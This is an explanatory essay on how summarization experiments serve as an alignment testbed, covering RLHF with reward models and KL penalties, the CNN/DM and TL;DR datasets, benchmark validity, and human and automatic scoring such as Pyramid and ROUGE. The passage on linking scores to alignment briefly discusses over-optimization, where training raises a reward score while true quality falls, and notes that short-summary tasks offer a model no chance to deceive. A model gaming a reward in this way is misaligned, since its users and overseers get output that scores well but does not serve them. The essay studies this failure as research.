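# What Summarization Experiments Can Show About Aligning AI Models

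## Why summarization became a test task for alignment

In automatic summarization, a computer turns a long text into a short one that keeps its main content. An extractive method selects parts of the original, usually whole sentences, while an abstractive method writes new sentences. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes extraction as easier but too restrictive, because it leaves no room for paraphrase.

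Since about 2019, summarization has also served as a testbed for AI alignment, the effort to get an AI system to do what its designers or users intend. Researchers use short summaries to try out or compare methods that they intend to apply much more widely. The systems they study are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict, and so to write, what comes next. In *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) suggest that training a model to summarize with human feedback can be a prototype for alignment problems with language models in general.

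Two OpenAI papers set the pattern. Earlier work on learning from human preferences had mostly used simulated environments. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to ordinary language, with two tasks in which a model continued a story in a given style and two in which it wrote summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) kept only the summarization tasks. Stiennon and colleagues objected that the usual training, in which a model learns to imitate human text, does not penalize an invented fact more than an unexpected synonym and teaches the model to copy people's bad summaries along with their good ones. OpenAI presented the project as safety work, meant to bring what a model learns to do closer to what people want.

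Summarization suited alignment experiments because no formula defines a good summary. Unlike arithmetic, which a program can check, a summary needs a reader to judge whether it conveys its source. The standard automatic score, ROUGE, counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person, and critics had long faulted it for agreeing poorly with readers' judgments. Stiennon and colleagues asked their labelers, the paid workers who judged summaries, to look for six things: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The earlier items weighed more, but there was no fixed rule for trading one against another. In one example, the writer of a post dreads shopping for a wedding dress without a mother. One summary wrongly reported doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only the fear of crying and offending the future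 mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

People can also make such comparisons fairly quickly, since both the source and the summary are short. Ziegler and colleagues at first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but found that two good labelers would use the scale differently and that scores drifted as the model changed. Picking the best of several summaries worked better, though people still disagreed. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, the researchers themselves agreed about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons, and collecting their training data still took thousands of hours of labelers' time.

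Finally, a false statement in a summary does little harm, and anyone can catch it by reading the original. Stiennon and colleagues expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes, and researchers dispute how much a task without such mistakes can teach about them. OpenAI also considered it fairly straightforward to judge what makes a good summary, compared with tasks where people disagree about the right behavior. Hagendorff and Fabi object to the conclusion that it therefore matters less who judges summaries. They argue that machines that summarize may come to shape how people see the world, and that it would be a problem if some groups had no say in what the summaries contain.

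### The two datasets

Most summarization research in 2020 used CNN/DM, the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which was originally built to test reading comprehension. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) collected 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, together with the bullet points that both websites print beside their stories. It replaced names in the bullet points with blanks and had models fill them in. Summarization researchers later joined each article's bullet points into a single text and used it as the reference summary, as *Newsroom* (2018) recounts. The articles average about 800 words and the summaries 56, according to See and colleagues.

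News writers put the main facts at the top, so a program that copies the first three sentences of an article, a baseline called lead-3, does very well. *Sentence Centrality Revisited for Unsupervised Summarization* (2019) calls it extremely difficult to beat on CNN/DM, and *Neural Text Summarization* found that the best models of the time were only slightly ahead of it.

Stiennon and colleagues ran into the same problem with human judges. On a seven-point scale, their labelers gave lead-3 an average of 6.23 and the reference summaries 5.54. Much of the gap came from length, since lead-3 summaries were about 50% longer, but the researchers estimated that lead-3 would still score 5.68 at equal length. They then read through the judgments to check for labeling mistakes. Lead-3 had won by three points or more in 20 of 143 cases. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 omitted a key point of the article,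 often because the bullet points were written for readers who had already seen the headline, and 10 contained information that was not in the article. If copying three sentences beats the human reference, it is hard to show that a better training method improves summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues used TL;DR, a dataset of about three million Reddit posts with short summaries by the people who wrote them. The name stands for "too long; didn't read", the label Reddit users give these summaries. Stiennon and colleagues removed duplicates and kept only posts of at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) from forums that a general reader could follow. They also kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, so that differences in length would have less effect on judgments of quality. That left 123,169 posts. About two thirds of them concern relationships, which are a small part of what people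 write about.

Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying does poorly on these posts. But a year earlier, Ziegler and colleagues' labelers had preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the poster's own summary 97 percent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that their labelers had mainly checked for copying, a fast way to make sure that a summary is accurate. The two teams filtered the posts differently, but the conflicting results are more likely due to differences in how they trained and supervised their labelers. If so, the difficulty of TL;DR depends partly on who is judging. CNN/DM kept a smaller role in the 2020 work, as a check on whether a model trained on Reddit posts could summarize news.

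### How a model learns from human choices

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model already trained on general text. Researchers fine-tune this model, meaning they train it further on a narrower set of examples, here the TL;DR posts and their human summaries. The result is the supervised model. A copy of it becomes the policy, the model that writes the summaries and is changed by the rest of the process.

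The researchers then collect comparisons between two summaries of the same post, drawn from sources that include the current policy, the supervised model and the human references. A labeler first notes how they understand each summary without seeing the post, then compares the two on a nine-point scale that runs from confidence that one is better to confidence that the other is.

These choices train the reward model, a copy of the supervised model with a new final layer that produces a single number in place of text. Training adjusts it to make the following loss as small as possible:

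$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\,i)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a post, $y_0$ and $y_1$ are two summaries of it, and $i$ is the index of the one the labeler preferred, so $y_{1-i}$ is the other. The set of human judgments is $D$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. The reward model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives summary $y$ of post $x$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the two summaries' scores into the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_i$.

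If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is one half and the loss for that pair is 0.69. If the preferred summary scores two points higher, the chance is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave it unchanged. Because the scores have no natural zero, Stiennon and colleagues shifted them so that the reference summaries averaged 0. A positive score therefore means only that the reward model predicts the summary is better than a typical Reddit user's.

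In the last step the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy, a little at a time, so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. The quantity that PPO raises is the score minus a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

$R(x,y)$ is the full reward for summary $y$ of post $x$. $\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with its own adjustable parameters $\phi$, writes $y$ given $x$. $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the supervised model, which stays fixed. $\beta$ controls how strongly the reward penalizes the policy for moving away from the supervised model. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own summaries, equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure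 of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is why the penalty is called a KL penalty.

In their main runs, Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. With this setting, if the policy is a hundred times more likely than the supervised model to write a given summary, the penalty lowers that summary's reward by 0.23 points. The penalty keeps the policy from settling on a single way of writing. It also keeps the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, since the reward model's scores for very different text may be meaningless. Researchers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's summaries and repeat the steps.

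Ziegler and colleagues note that the objective has a known solution, in which each summary's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the summary's score, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. PPO only approximates this solution. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the same solution and trains the policy on the human choices without a separate reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such direct methods and AI-generated feedback as additional options and does not regard RLHF as obsolete.

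### From a summary score to alignment

The Reddit summaries known as TL;DR have stayed in use longer than the models OpenAI first trained on them. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) describes TL;DR as having "become a common benchmark for measuring alignment". *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses it to test a variant of DPO meant to cope with mistaken human choices. *GVPO++* (2026) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on OpenAI's Reddit data, once with DPO and once with a new method, and concludes from the new method's better results that the method is effective for alignment beyond reasoning tasks. Accepting that conclusion means generalizing from scores on short summaries to AI systems as a whole, and social scientists have names for the ways such an inference can fail.

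*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct is a quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Intelligence and alignment are both constructs. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what it is meant to measure. It reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 53 percent offered any evidence of construct validity. Alignment benchmarks often aimed to measure qualities with contested definitions, such as harmlessness.

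*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models and found that benchmarks of the same safety concept often ranked them quite differently. One widely reported test of social bias gave rankings closer to those of reasoning tests than of other bias tests. Weak agreement may mean that some of the benchmarks are invalid, or that they use different but defensible definitions of the same word, and the rankings alone cannot show which.

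External validity concerns where a finding holds. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) it is the question of whether a causal relationship persists across different people, settings, treatments and outcomes. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, put it in symbols that fit training experiments:

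$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a)\mid\psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset)\mid\psi]$$

The recipe $\psi$ is everything that goes into training a model, such as its size and data. The treatment $a$ is a change to that recipe, such as using DPO instead of PPO. $y(a)$ is the measured outcome with the change, $y(\emptyset)$ is the outcome without it, and $\tau$ is the average difference between them. A summarization experiment estimates $\tau$ for a particular recipe, often a small model and a set of Reddit posts. The estimate has external validity if $\tau$ would be similar for a large general assistant, and construct validity if $y$, the share of summaries that judges prefer, measures alignment. König and colleagues add that experiments on small models cannot by themselves establish that a result holds for large ones. Establishing that requires further experiments at the larger scale.

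For summaries, the inference from a score to alignment in general has four links.

1. The score tracks summary quality. Whether it comes from ROUGE, a reward model or a panel of people, better summaries have to receive higher scores.
2. The score still tracks quality once models are trained on it. Training finds whatever raises the score, including features that have nothing to do with quality. Agreement with readers on ordinary summaries, measured beforehand, leaves this open.
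3. The order of methods holds elsewhere. If one method beats another on Reddit posts, it also does so on other tasks, with other data and in larger models.
4. The task contains the failures that matter elsewhere. A model that summarizes a short post has no tools to misuse and little chance to hide an error from a reader who has the post at hand. Bean and colleagues use the term content validity for the question of whether a task represents every important aspect of what it is supposed to measure.

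Each link can fail even if the others hold. For example, one method might outperform another on every task anyone tries, even though none of those tasks gives a model an opportunity to deceive.

An argument needs more or fewer of the links depending on what it sets out to prove. The most modest claim is that a method can work at all. In 2019 it was unclear how well learning from human preferences would carry over from simulated environments to large language models and real text. One success is enough to show that the method can work there, provided the score tracked quality and kept tracking it during training.

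One clear case is also enough to show that a failure exists, but demonstrating it requires two measurements. Suppose an experimenter wants to demonstrate over-optimization, in which training raises a score while true quality falls. The experimenter needs the score and a judgment of quality that was not used in training. The divergence between the two is the finding rather than a defect of the experiment. A single case does not show how often the failure happens or whether it occurs in larger models.

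A scoring error can reverse a comparison between two methods if it favors one of them, but not if it raises both scores equally. If judges like long summaries, for example, the method that writes longer ones gains an advantage it may not deserve. A conclusion about which method summarizes better depends only on the scores, but a developer who uses it to choose a method for a chatbot also assumes that the methods would rank in the same order there.

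Calling a system safe is a claim about everything it might do in use, including in situations nobody has tried, so a single counterexample refutes it. Favorable results support the claim only to the extent that the tests included situations in which the system could do serious harm. The claim therefore depends on all four links, and most heavily on the requirement that the task contain the failures that matter elsewhere.

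## Human scoring of what a summary contains

Summaries written by people are an obvious standard for checking whether a score tracks summary quality, but people summarize the same text differently. Rath, Resnick and Savage (1961), in *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences*, compared the sentences that people and computer programs chose to represent an article. The programs, which looked for frequent words, agreed closely with each other. People agreed with each other more than chance would predict but far less than the programs did, and people and programs agreed very little.

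*Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries* (Passonneau and Nenkova, 2003) describes a study in which six people each chose 20 sentences from each of ten *Scientific American* articles. On average, all six had only 1.6 sentences in common, and they agreed with their own earlier choices only 55 percent of the time. The study counted only identical sentences, and two sentences in an article can report the same fact, so agreement on content was probably higher. People also seem to agree more on the main points than on the rest. Passonneau and Nenkova cite Jing and colleagues (1998), who found good agreement on very short summaries and less agreement when the same people had to produce longer ones.

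### Usefulness and coverage

One way around the disagreement is to measure whether a summary helps someone do a job, whatever it contains. The US government tried this in May 1998 with an evaluation called SUMMAC. *TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference* (2000), an overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls it the first large evaluation of summarization systems that was independent of their developers.

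Mani, House and colleagues (1999), in *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation*, recruited 51 professional information analysts. In the main task, an analyst read a topic and either a news article or a summary of one, then decided whether the article was relevant to the topic. With full articles, analysts took 59 seconds per decision and had an F-score of 0.67. (The F-score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when analysts miss relevant articles or accept irrelevant ones.) With summaries of no fixed length, some as short as 17 percent of the article, they took 33 seconds and scored 0.64. With summaries limited to a tenth of the article's length, they took 20 seconds and scored 0.53. When they read only the opening tenth of the article, they scored 0.42.

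Mani and colleagues conclude that summaries nearly halved the time with no significant loss of accuracy. But their test counted only differences of about 0.10 or more as significant, so a modest loss remains possible. Most of the extra errors came from summaries that left out what made the article relevant.

Disagreement also arose when 14 analysts judged the same full articles. They were unanimous in only 16.6 percent of cases, and their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.38. In a second task, analysts sorted articles into five categories or none, and kappa was 0.29. The accuracy scores from that task did not separate any of the 14 competing systems from the others. Each analyst worked for 16 to 20 hours, far too long for a developer to repeat the test after every change to a system.

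NIST returned to comparing content in the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of evaluations that began in 2001. *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation* (Harman and Over, 2004) describes the first three rounds. Ten retired information analysts assembled sets of about ten documents and wrote the reference summaries. An assessor then went through a reference one unit (roughly a clause) at a time. For each unit, the assessor marked every sentence in a system's summary that shared some of the unit's content, and rated how much of the unit those sentences covered together, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). The summary's coverage score was the average rating over all units.

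Such ratings are hard to give consistently. In *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries*, Lin and Hovy show a case from 2001 in which an assessor had to decide how far "Thousands of people are feared dead" covers a reference that puts the deaths at 3,000 and perhaps 5,000. Because many systems copied sentences from the source, assessors often judged the same sentence more than once. In the single-document task, 18 percent of the 5,921 judgments included conflicting scores for the same units, compared with 7.6 percent in the multi-document task. Later papers tend to quote only the single-document result, saying that assessors agreed with themselves 82 percent of the time.

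The choice of reference also affected the scores. Harman and Over report an experiment in which one person scored the summaries of 20 document sets against two further references by different writers. For 50-word summaries, the score changed on average by about 48 percent of the higher value. For a set about military aircraft crashes, one writer explained in general terms how the press reports crashes and how the authorities investigate them, while the other listed crashes by year and type of aircraft. No 50-word summary could cover both. When NIST kept the reference the same and changed the judge in 2002, the scores of 50-word summaries changed by a similar proportion.

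Even so, the average scores of whole systems were fairly stable. In 2003 four people wrote references for each of 30 document sets, and each judged the systems against their own. The four resulting sets of system scores had correlations of 0.79 to 0.90 with one another, where 1 is a perfect correlation. With two sets of references in the 2001 experiment, the correlation was only 0.64. A strict judge lowers every system's score without changing their order, and the tendency of particular judges to favor particular systems was about the size of the noise. Harman and Over warn that the scores are unreliable for any single set of documents. Researchers can use them to compare two methods on average, but they are little help in judging a single summary.

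### Factoids

Van Halteren and Teufel studied the disagreement itself. For their 2003 paper, *Examining the consensus between human summaries*, they collected 50 summaries of one BBC report on the killing of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn, each about 100 words long. They divided the summaries into factoids, the smallest pieces of information that distinguish one summary from another. "The police have arrested a white Dutch man" contains five: someone arrested a suspect, the police did it, and the suspect was white, Dutch and male. If the summaries had always mentioned the suspect's nationality and sex together, the two facts would have counted as one factoid.

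Each summary contained between 32 and 55 factoids, and the 50 summaries together contained 256 distinct ones. Only three appeared in every summary, and they amount to the sentence "Fortuyn was murdered." The factoids that at least half the writers included fill 47 words. To reach 100 words, the length available to each writer, van Halteren and Teufel had to include every factoid that at least 30 percent of the writers mentioned. They looked for groups of writers with a common point of view and found no clear groups. The writers roughly agreed on which factoids were most important, but each chose a different selection.

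With so little overlap, one person's summary is a poor standard. Van Halteren and Teufel ranked the 50 summaries by their similarity to one of them, then by their similarity to another. Across pairs of such rankings, the correlation averaged 0.20. For some pairs it was as low as -0.51, meaning that summaries ranked high on one list tended to rank low on the other.

Some of this variation came from outside knowledge or error rather than legitimate differences of opinion. Of the 256 factoids, 87 were not in the article. Some of these came from what the writers already knew or believed, and others were wrong, such as the claim that police arrested the suspect at the scene. Forty of the writers were Dutch students working in English, and the other ten were researchers and native or near-native speakers. Pooled references from the ten researchers gave more consistent rankings (a correlation of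 0.74) than pooled references from groups of ten students (0.55 to 0.63).

Teufel and van Halteren turned the idea into a score in *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis* (2004). For each factoid it contains, a summary gets one point for every human summary that contains the same factoid. The two researchers worked independently on two texts and agreed closely on which factoids each summary contained, with kappas of 0.86 and 0.87. They agreed less well on how to divide the text into factoids, with a kappa of 0.70.

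### The Pyramid method

In the same year, Nenkova and Passonneau's *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* proposed a four-step method that uses the same kind of weights but compares a summary's total with the best total it could have reached.

1. Several people summarize the same source. Their summaries are the references.
2. Annotators compare the references and identify each piece of information that they contain, whatever words the writers used. These pieces are the content units, and none is longer than a clause.
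3. Each unit receives a weight equal to the number of references that express it.
4. An annotator marks which units a new summary expresses, adds up their weights, and divides by the highest total possible for that number of units.

For example, in four reference summaries about the Lockerbie bombing, one writer said two Libyans were "accused" and three said they were "indicted". These four statements form one unit with a weight of 4. Three of the writers gave the year, 1991, which forms a second unit with a weight of 3. The method is named after a pyramid because a few units with high weights sit on top of many with low weights.

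Suppose that four references yield five units with weights of 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, and that a new summary expresses the units weighted 4, 2 and 1. Its total is 7. The three heaviest units add up to 10, so the score is 7/10, or 0.7. The general formula is

$$P = \frac{D}{\text{Max}}, \qquad D = \sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,D_i, \qquad \text{Max} = \sum_{i=j+1}^{n} i\,|T_i| + j\left(X - \sum_{i=j+1}^{n} |T_i|\right)$$

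Here $n$ is the number of references, $D_i$ is the number of units of weight $i$ in the new summary, and $|T_i|$ is the number of units of weight $i$ in the pyramid. $X$ is the total number of units in the new summary, and $j$ is the lowest weight of any unit in the best possible summary with $X$ units. In the example, $X$ and $j$ are both 3, and Max is $4 \times 1 + 3 \times (3-1) = 10$.

A two-unit summary could score a perfect 1 by including the unit of weight 4 and either unit of weight 3. Two summaries can therefore differ in half of their content and both get a perfect score. Comparison with a single reference doesn't allow for this, because every departure from that reference counts as a fault.

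Statements that appear in no reference have a weight of zero. If the example summary made one such statement in addition to its three units, its total would still be 7, but the best total for four units is 12, so its score would fall to 0.58. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) also defines a modified score, in which $X$ is the average number of units in the references. The example references express about three units each, so the modified score is 7/10 with or without the extra statement. In the 2005 round of DUC, the modified score distinguished better between systems and was less sensitive to annotators' mistakes. It also reduced annotators' work, because they didn't have to divide up and count material that matched nothing in the pyramid.

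Agreement among annotators was good when the method's inventors did the work and more mixed when others did. Nenkova and Passonneau each annotated the same four summaries and reached 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 2005, 26 untrained volunteers matched system summaries to finished pyramids, sometimes under time pressure. For the six document sets that two people annotated, alpha was between 0.49 and 0.68. Yet the scores from these annotations correlated at 0.76 to 0.95. Two annotators can find different units in a summary and arrive at similar totals, so the total is more trustworthy than the list of what a summary contains or lacks, which a developer would use to improve a system.

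### How many references are enough

Four writers' summaries of articles on a crisis at Philippine Airlines show how much can depend on the number of references. Nenkova and Passonneau scored each summary first against the other three and then against a pyramid of nine, with these results:

| Writer | Score with three references | Score with nine references |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| H | 0.67 | 0.56 |
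| I | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| J | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The order of the four is exactly reversed. Several facts that Writer A left out, including a failed rescue by the airline Cathay Pacific, had low weights in the small pyramid but high weights in the large one.

Nenkova and Passonneau tested how many references would prevent such reversals. They used ten summaries of each of three document sets and tried pyramids built from one to nine references. They treated scores less than 0.06 apart as equal, because two annotations of the same material could differ by that much. With one reference, the result of comparing two summaries differed from the nine-reference result 35 percent of the time, and the worse summary scored higher in 8 percent of the pairs with a real difference. With five references, the overall rate fell to 10 percent and there were almost no reversals. They recommended using four or five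 references.

Teufel and van Halteren had concluded that 20 to 30 references were needed. With ten references drawn at random from their pool, two rankings of the same summaries had an average correlation of 0.76, and it took 19 references to reach 0.9. Nenkova and colleagues attribute the difference between the two teams' estimates to the standard each team set. Suppose six systems score 0.69, 0.68 and so on down to 0.64 with one set of references, and the same scores in the opposite order with another. The correlation between the two rankings is -1, but the 0.06 rule counts all six systems as equally good both times because their scores differ by at most 0.05.

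The explanation is convincing, but five references may still be too few. Nenkova and Passonneau treated the nine-reference score as correct and built every smaller pyramid they tested from some of the same nine summaries, so the small and large pyramids were bound to agree to some extent. Teufel and van Halteren ran a harder test by drawing separate samples for each ranking, though they worked with a single text at a time. Averaging over many texts should reduce the number of references needed to rank systems, as it did in NIST's experiments, but not the number needed to judge one summary.

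### Cheaper versions

Nenkova and Passonneau acknowledged that building pyramids by hand was too laborious for large-scale use. In *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, Shapira and colleagues (2019) divided the work among crowd workers, a method called LitePyramid. Some workers list the units in each reference separately, and others check a random sample of these units against a system's summary. Nobody merges duplicates or assigns weights, so a fact that several references mention is listed several times and is more likely to be sampled. These scores agreed with expert Pyramid scores better than overall ratings of the summaries did.

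Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, simplified the task further for a benchmark called RoSE. They broke references into atomic content units, facts too simple to need further division, and crowd workers marked which units each summary contained. This makes it much easier to agree on whether a summary contains a given fact. The basic score is the share of units present. The benchmark has about 22,000 annotated summaries from 28 systems on three datasets, far more than earlier Pyramid studies had. But each text has only one reference, so RoSE again relies, as DUC did, on one person's view of which facts belong in a summary. The units have no weights, and a fact that any writer would include counts as much as one that only the reference's writer cared about. On CNN/DM, one of the three datasets, the references are the same bullet points that Stiennon and colleagues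 had found to omit key points of the article.

Computers can do much of the remaining work. In *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation*, Zhang and Bansal (2021) used a model that predicts whether one text implies another, instead of crowd workers, to check units. *QAPyramid* (2025) divides references into questions and answers, which are finer units, and also automates the checking. Automation lowers the cost per summary, but someone still has to write the references, and a system gets no credit for including content that the references leave out.

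### What content scores leave out

Pyramid was designed to avoid penalizing a summary for differing from one writer's version when other writers would have approved of it. It succeeds at that, but it does not measure everything that makes a summary good.

Pyramid scoring does not check faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports what the summary says. Teufel and van Halteren annotated machine summaries and found an invented invasion of Saudi Arabia in an account of Iraq's attack on Kuwait. A Pyramid annotator would give the invasion a weight of zero, the same as a true but minor detail. It would lower the modified score only by taking up space that other content could have used. Scoring against references can also reward a distortion. In the BBC report on Fortuyn, a journalist gave the opinion that the place where Fortuyn was shot would have been hard to get into. Every summary that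 used this presented it as a fact, so agreement among the writers would have added weight to the misreading.

Pyramid also does not measure readability. A summary could receive the same content score if its sentences were put in random order. Nenkova and colleagues assumed that someone would rate the language separately.

Finally, the weights reflect what writers, assumed to be equally capable, chose to include, not what a particular reader needs. An official reviewing security at Dutch broadcasters would want to know about the guards and the entrance, which few general summaries of the Fortuyn report would have room for. In 2005, DUC narrowed the problem by giving each set of articles a question, such as how an industrial espionage case between General Motors and Volkswagen had unfolded. Two assessors then rated how well each summary responded to its question. Across 25 systems, their ratings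 had a correlation of 0.83 with each other, and modified Pyramid scores had correlations of 0.81 and 0.90 with the two assessors' ratings. So when the purpose is explicit, a content score can agree with a person about as well as two people agree with each other.

### Human intent as one target

The definition of alignment is simplest to apply when a system's designers and users all intend the same thing. The summary studies give reason to doubt that they do, even on a task as simple as shortening a news report. Fifty writers with identical instructions agreed on only three facts, and the people in the 1961 study did not reliably agree with their own earlier choices. These disagreements were about which facts to mention, and people may divide along clearer lines where values or interests conflict. Still, a model may be doing what people want even if its summary differs from one person's. It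 may also serve some people badly despite a high average score.

Training can make the second problem worse. Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer summary A of some post, 40 percent prefer summary B, and a reward model of the kind Stiennon and colleagues used has learned this split perfectly. It then scores A higher than B by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. If the policy wrote A and B equally often before training, then under the exact solution to the training objective with $\beta = 0.05$, it would write A about 3,300 times as often as B ($e^{0.405/0.05}$). PPO may stop short of that ratio, but it still pushes the policy toward almost always choosing the summary that a modest majority of people prefer.

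With the same kind of split, Pyramid weights would give partial credit for the less common choice. If six of ten references contain one fact and four contain another, their weights are 6 and 4. A summary with only the second fact scores 4/6, and a longer summary can include both. But a system trained to maximize its Pyramid score would also include the first fact whenever it had room for only one, so readers who wanted the second would not get it.

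## Correlation studies of ROUGE

Developers need to know whether a change to a system has improved its summaries, but human scoring is too slow to use for every change. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* (2004) that one evaluation on the scale of DUC takes more than 3,000 hours of human work. Lin proposed an automatic score instead, ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation). It is still in use; *Information Satisfaction* (2026) lists several versions of it among its metrics. Researchers have been checking ROUGE against human judgments for over twenty years, and their results show how well an automatic score tracks summary quality and when it stops doing so.

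### How ROUGE counts

ROUGE-N counts n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{S \in \text{Refs}}\ \sum_{g_n \in S} \text{Count}_{\text{match}}(g_n)}{\sum_{S \in \text{Refs}}\ \sum_{g_n \in S} \text{Count}(g_n)}$$

Refs is the set of reference summaries, and $g_n$ is an n-gram in reference $S$. The denominator counts all the n-grams in the references, and the numerator counts those that the system's summary matches. The score is therefore recall, the share of the references' n-grams that the summary contains.

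Shared words are good evidence that two texts are about the same thing, but much weaker evidence that they make the same claim about it. Suppose the reference is "the bank rejected the merger". The summary "the bank approved the merger" matches four of its five words, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.8, although its meaning is the opposite. "Lenders turned down the deal" is correct but matches only one "the", so it scores 0.2. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of words, gives 0.5 to the wrong summary and 0 to the correct one. Lin's program can ignore very common words such as "the", but the wrong summary still gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.67, and the correct one gets 0.

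More references can help, because the program scores each summary against the reference that matches it best. It also leaves out one reference at a time and averages the results, so that it can score human summaries against each other in the same way. If a second writer had written "lenders turned down the deal", the correct summary would score 0.6 and the wrong one 0.5. But CNN/DM has only one reference per article.

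ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with or without other words in between. For a reference sentence $X$ of $m$ words and a summary sentence $Y$ of $n$ words,

$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

$R$ is recall, $P$ is precision (the share of the summary's words that match), and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to recall. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". Both "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" share one word pair with it, so they get the same ROUGE-2 score. With $\beta = 1$, ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5, because the first keeps three words in order and the second only two. ROUGE-L does not help with the bank example, where the scores are again 0.8 and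 0.2.

In DUC, Lin made $\beta$ so large that only recall counted. Recall alone is a reasonable measure when all summaries have the same length limit, but without a limit a system can raise its recall by writing longer summaries. Later versions of the program added precision for the other counts too, and papers on CNN/DM usually report $F$ multiplied by 100, so a "ROUGE-1 of 40" is an $F$ of 0.40 and a gain of one point is 0.01.

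### System-level and summary-level correlation

To validate a metric, researchers take summaries that people have scored, score them again with the metric, and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. They can do this in two ways, which Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, write out as formulas. Let $s_{ij}$ be the summary of article $i$ by system $j$, with $n$ articles and $J$ systems. Let $m$ be the metric, $h$ the human score and $K$ any measure of correlation. Then

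$$K^{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\big([m(s_{i1}),\dots,m(s_{iJ})],\ [h(s_{i1}),\dots,h(s_{iJ})]\big)$$

$$K^{\text{sys}} = K\big([\bar m_1,\dots,\bar m_J],\ [\bar h_1,\dots,\bar h_J]\big), \qquad \bar m_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m(s_{ij})$$

and $\bar h_j$ is the same average for the human scores. Summary-level correlation, $K^{\text{sum}}$, compares the summaries of one article with each other and then averages over articles. System-level correlation, $K^{\text{sys}}$, averages each system's scores first and then compares the systems.

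System-level correlation is usually higher than summary-level correlation, because random errors on single summaries cancel out when scores are averaged. *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2020) scored the quality of 1,500 summaries, 150 from each of ten systems, based on errors marked by annotators. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.78 with this score across the ten systems and 0.40 across the single summaries. For ROUGE-2, the figures were 0.73 and 0.32.

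A metric can also rank summaries well but systems badly. Suppose people score system A 10 points above system B on half of the articles and 9 points below it on the other half, so that A is better by half a point on average. Suppose also that a metric gives the same scores as people, except that it adds one point to each of B's summaries. It ranks the two summaries correctly for every article, yet it puts B ahead overall. Averaging reduces random errors but not a constant bias, and a small bias is enough to reverse the order of two systems with close scores. Bhandari and colleagues may have found such a case. For extractive systems on CNN/DM, MoverScore, a metric that compares words by meaning, had a correlation with human scores of 0.74 at summary level and 0.05 at system level.

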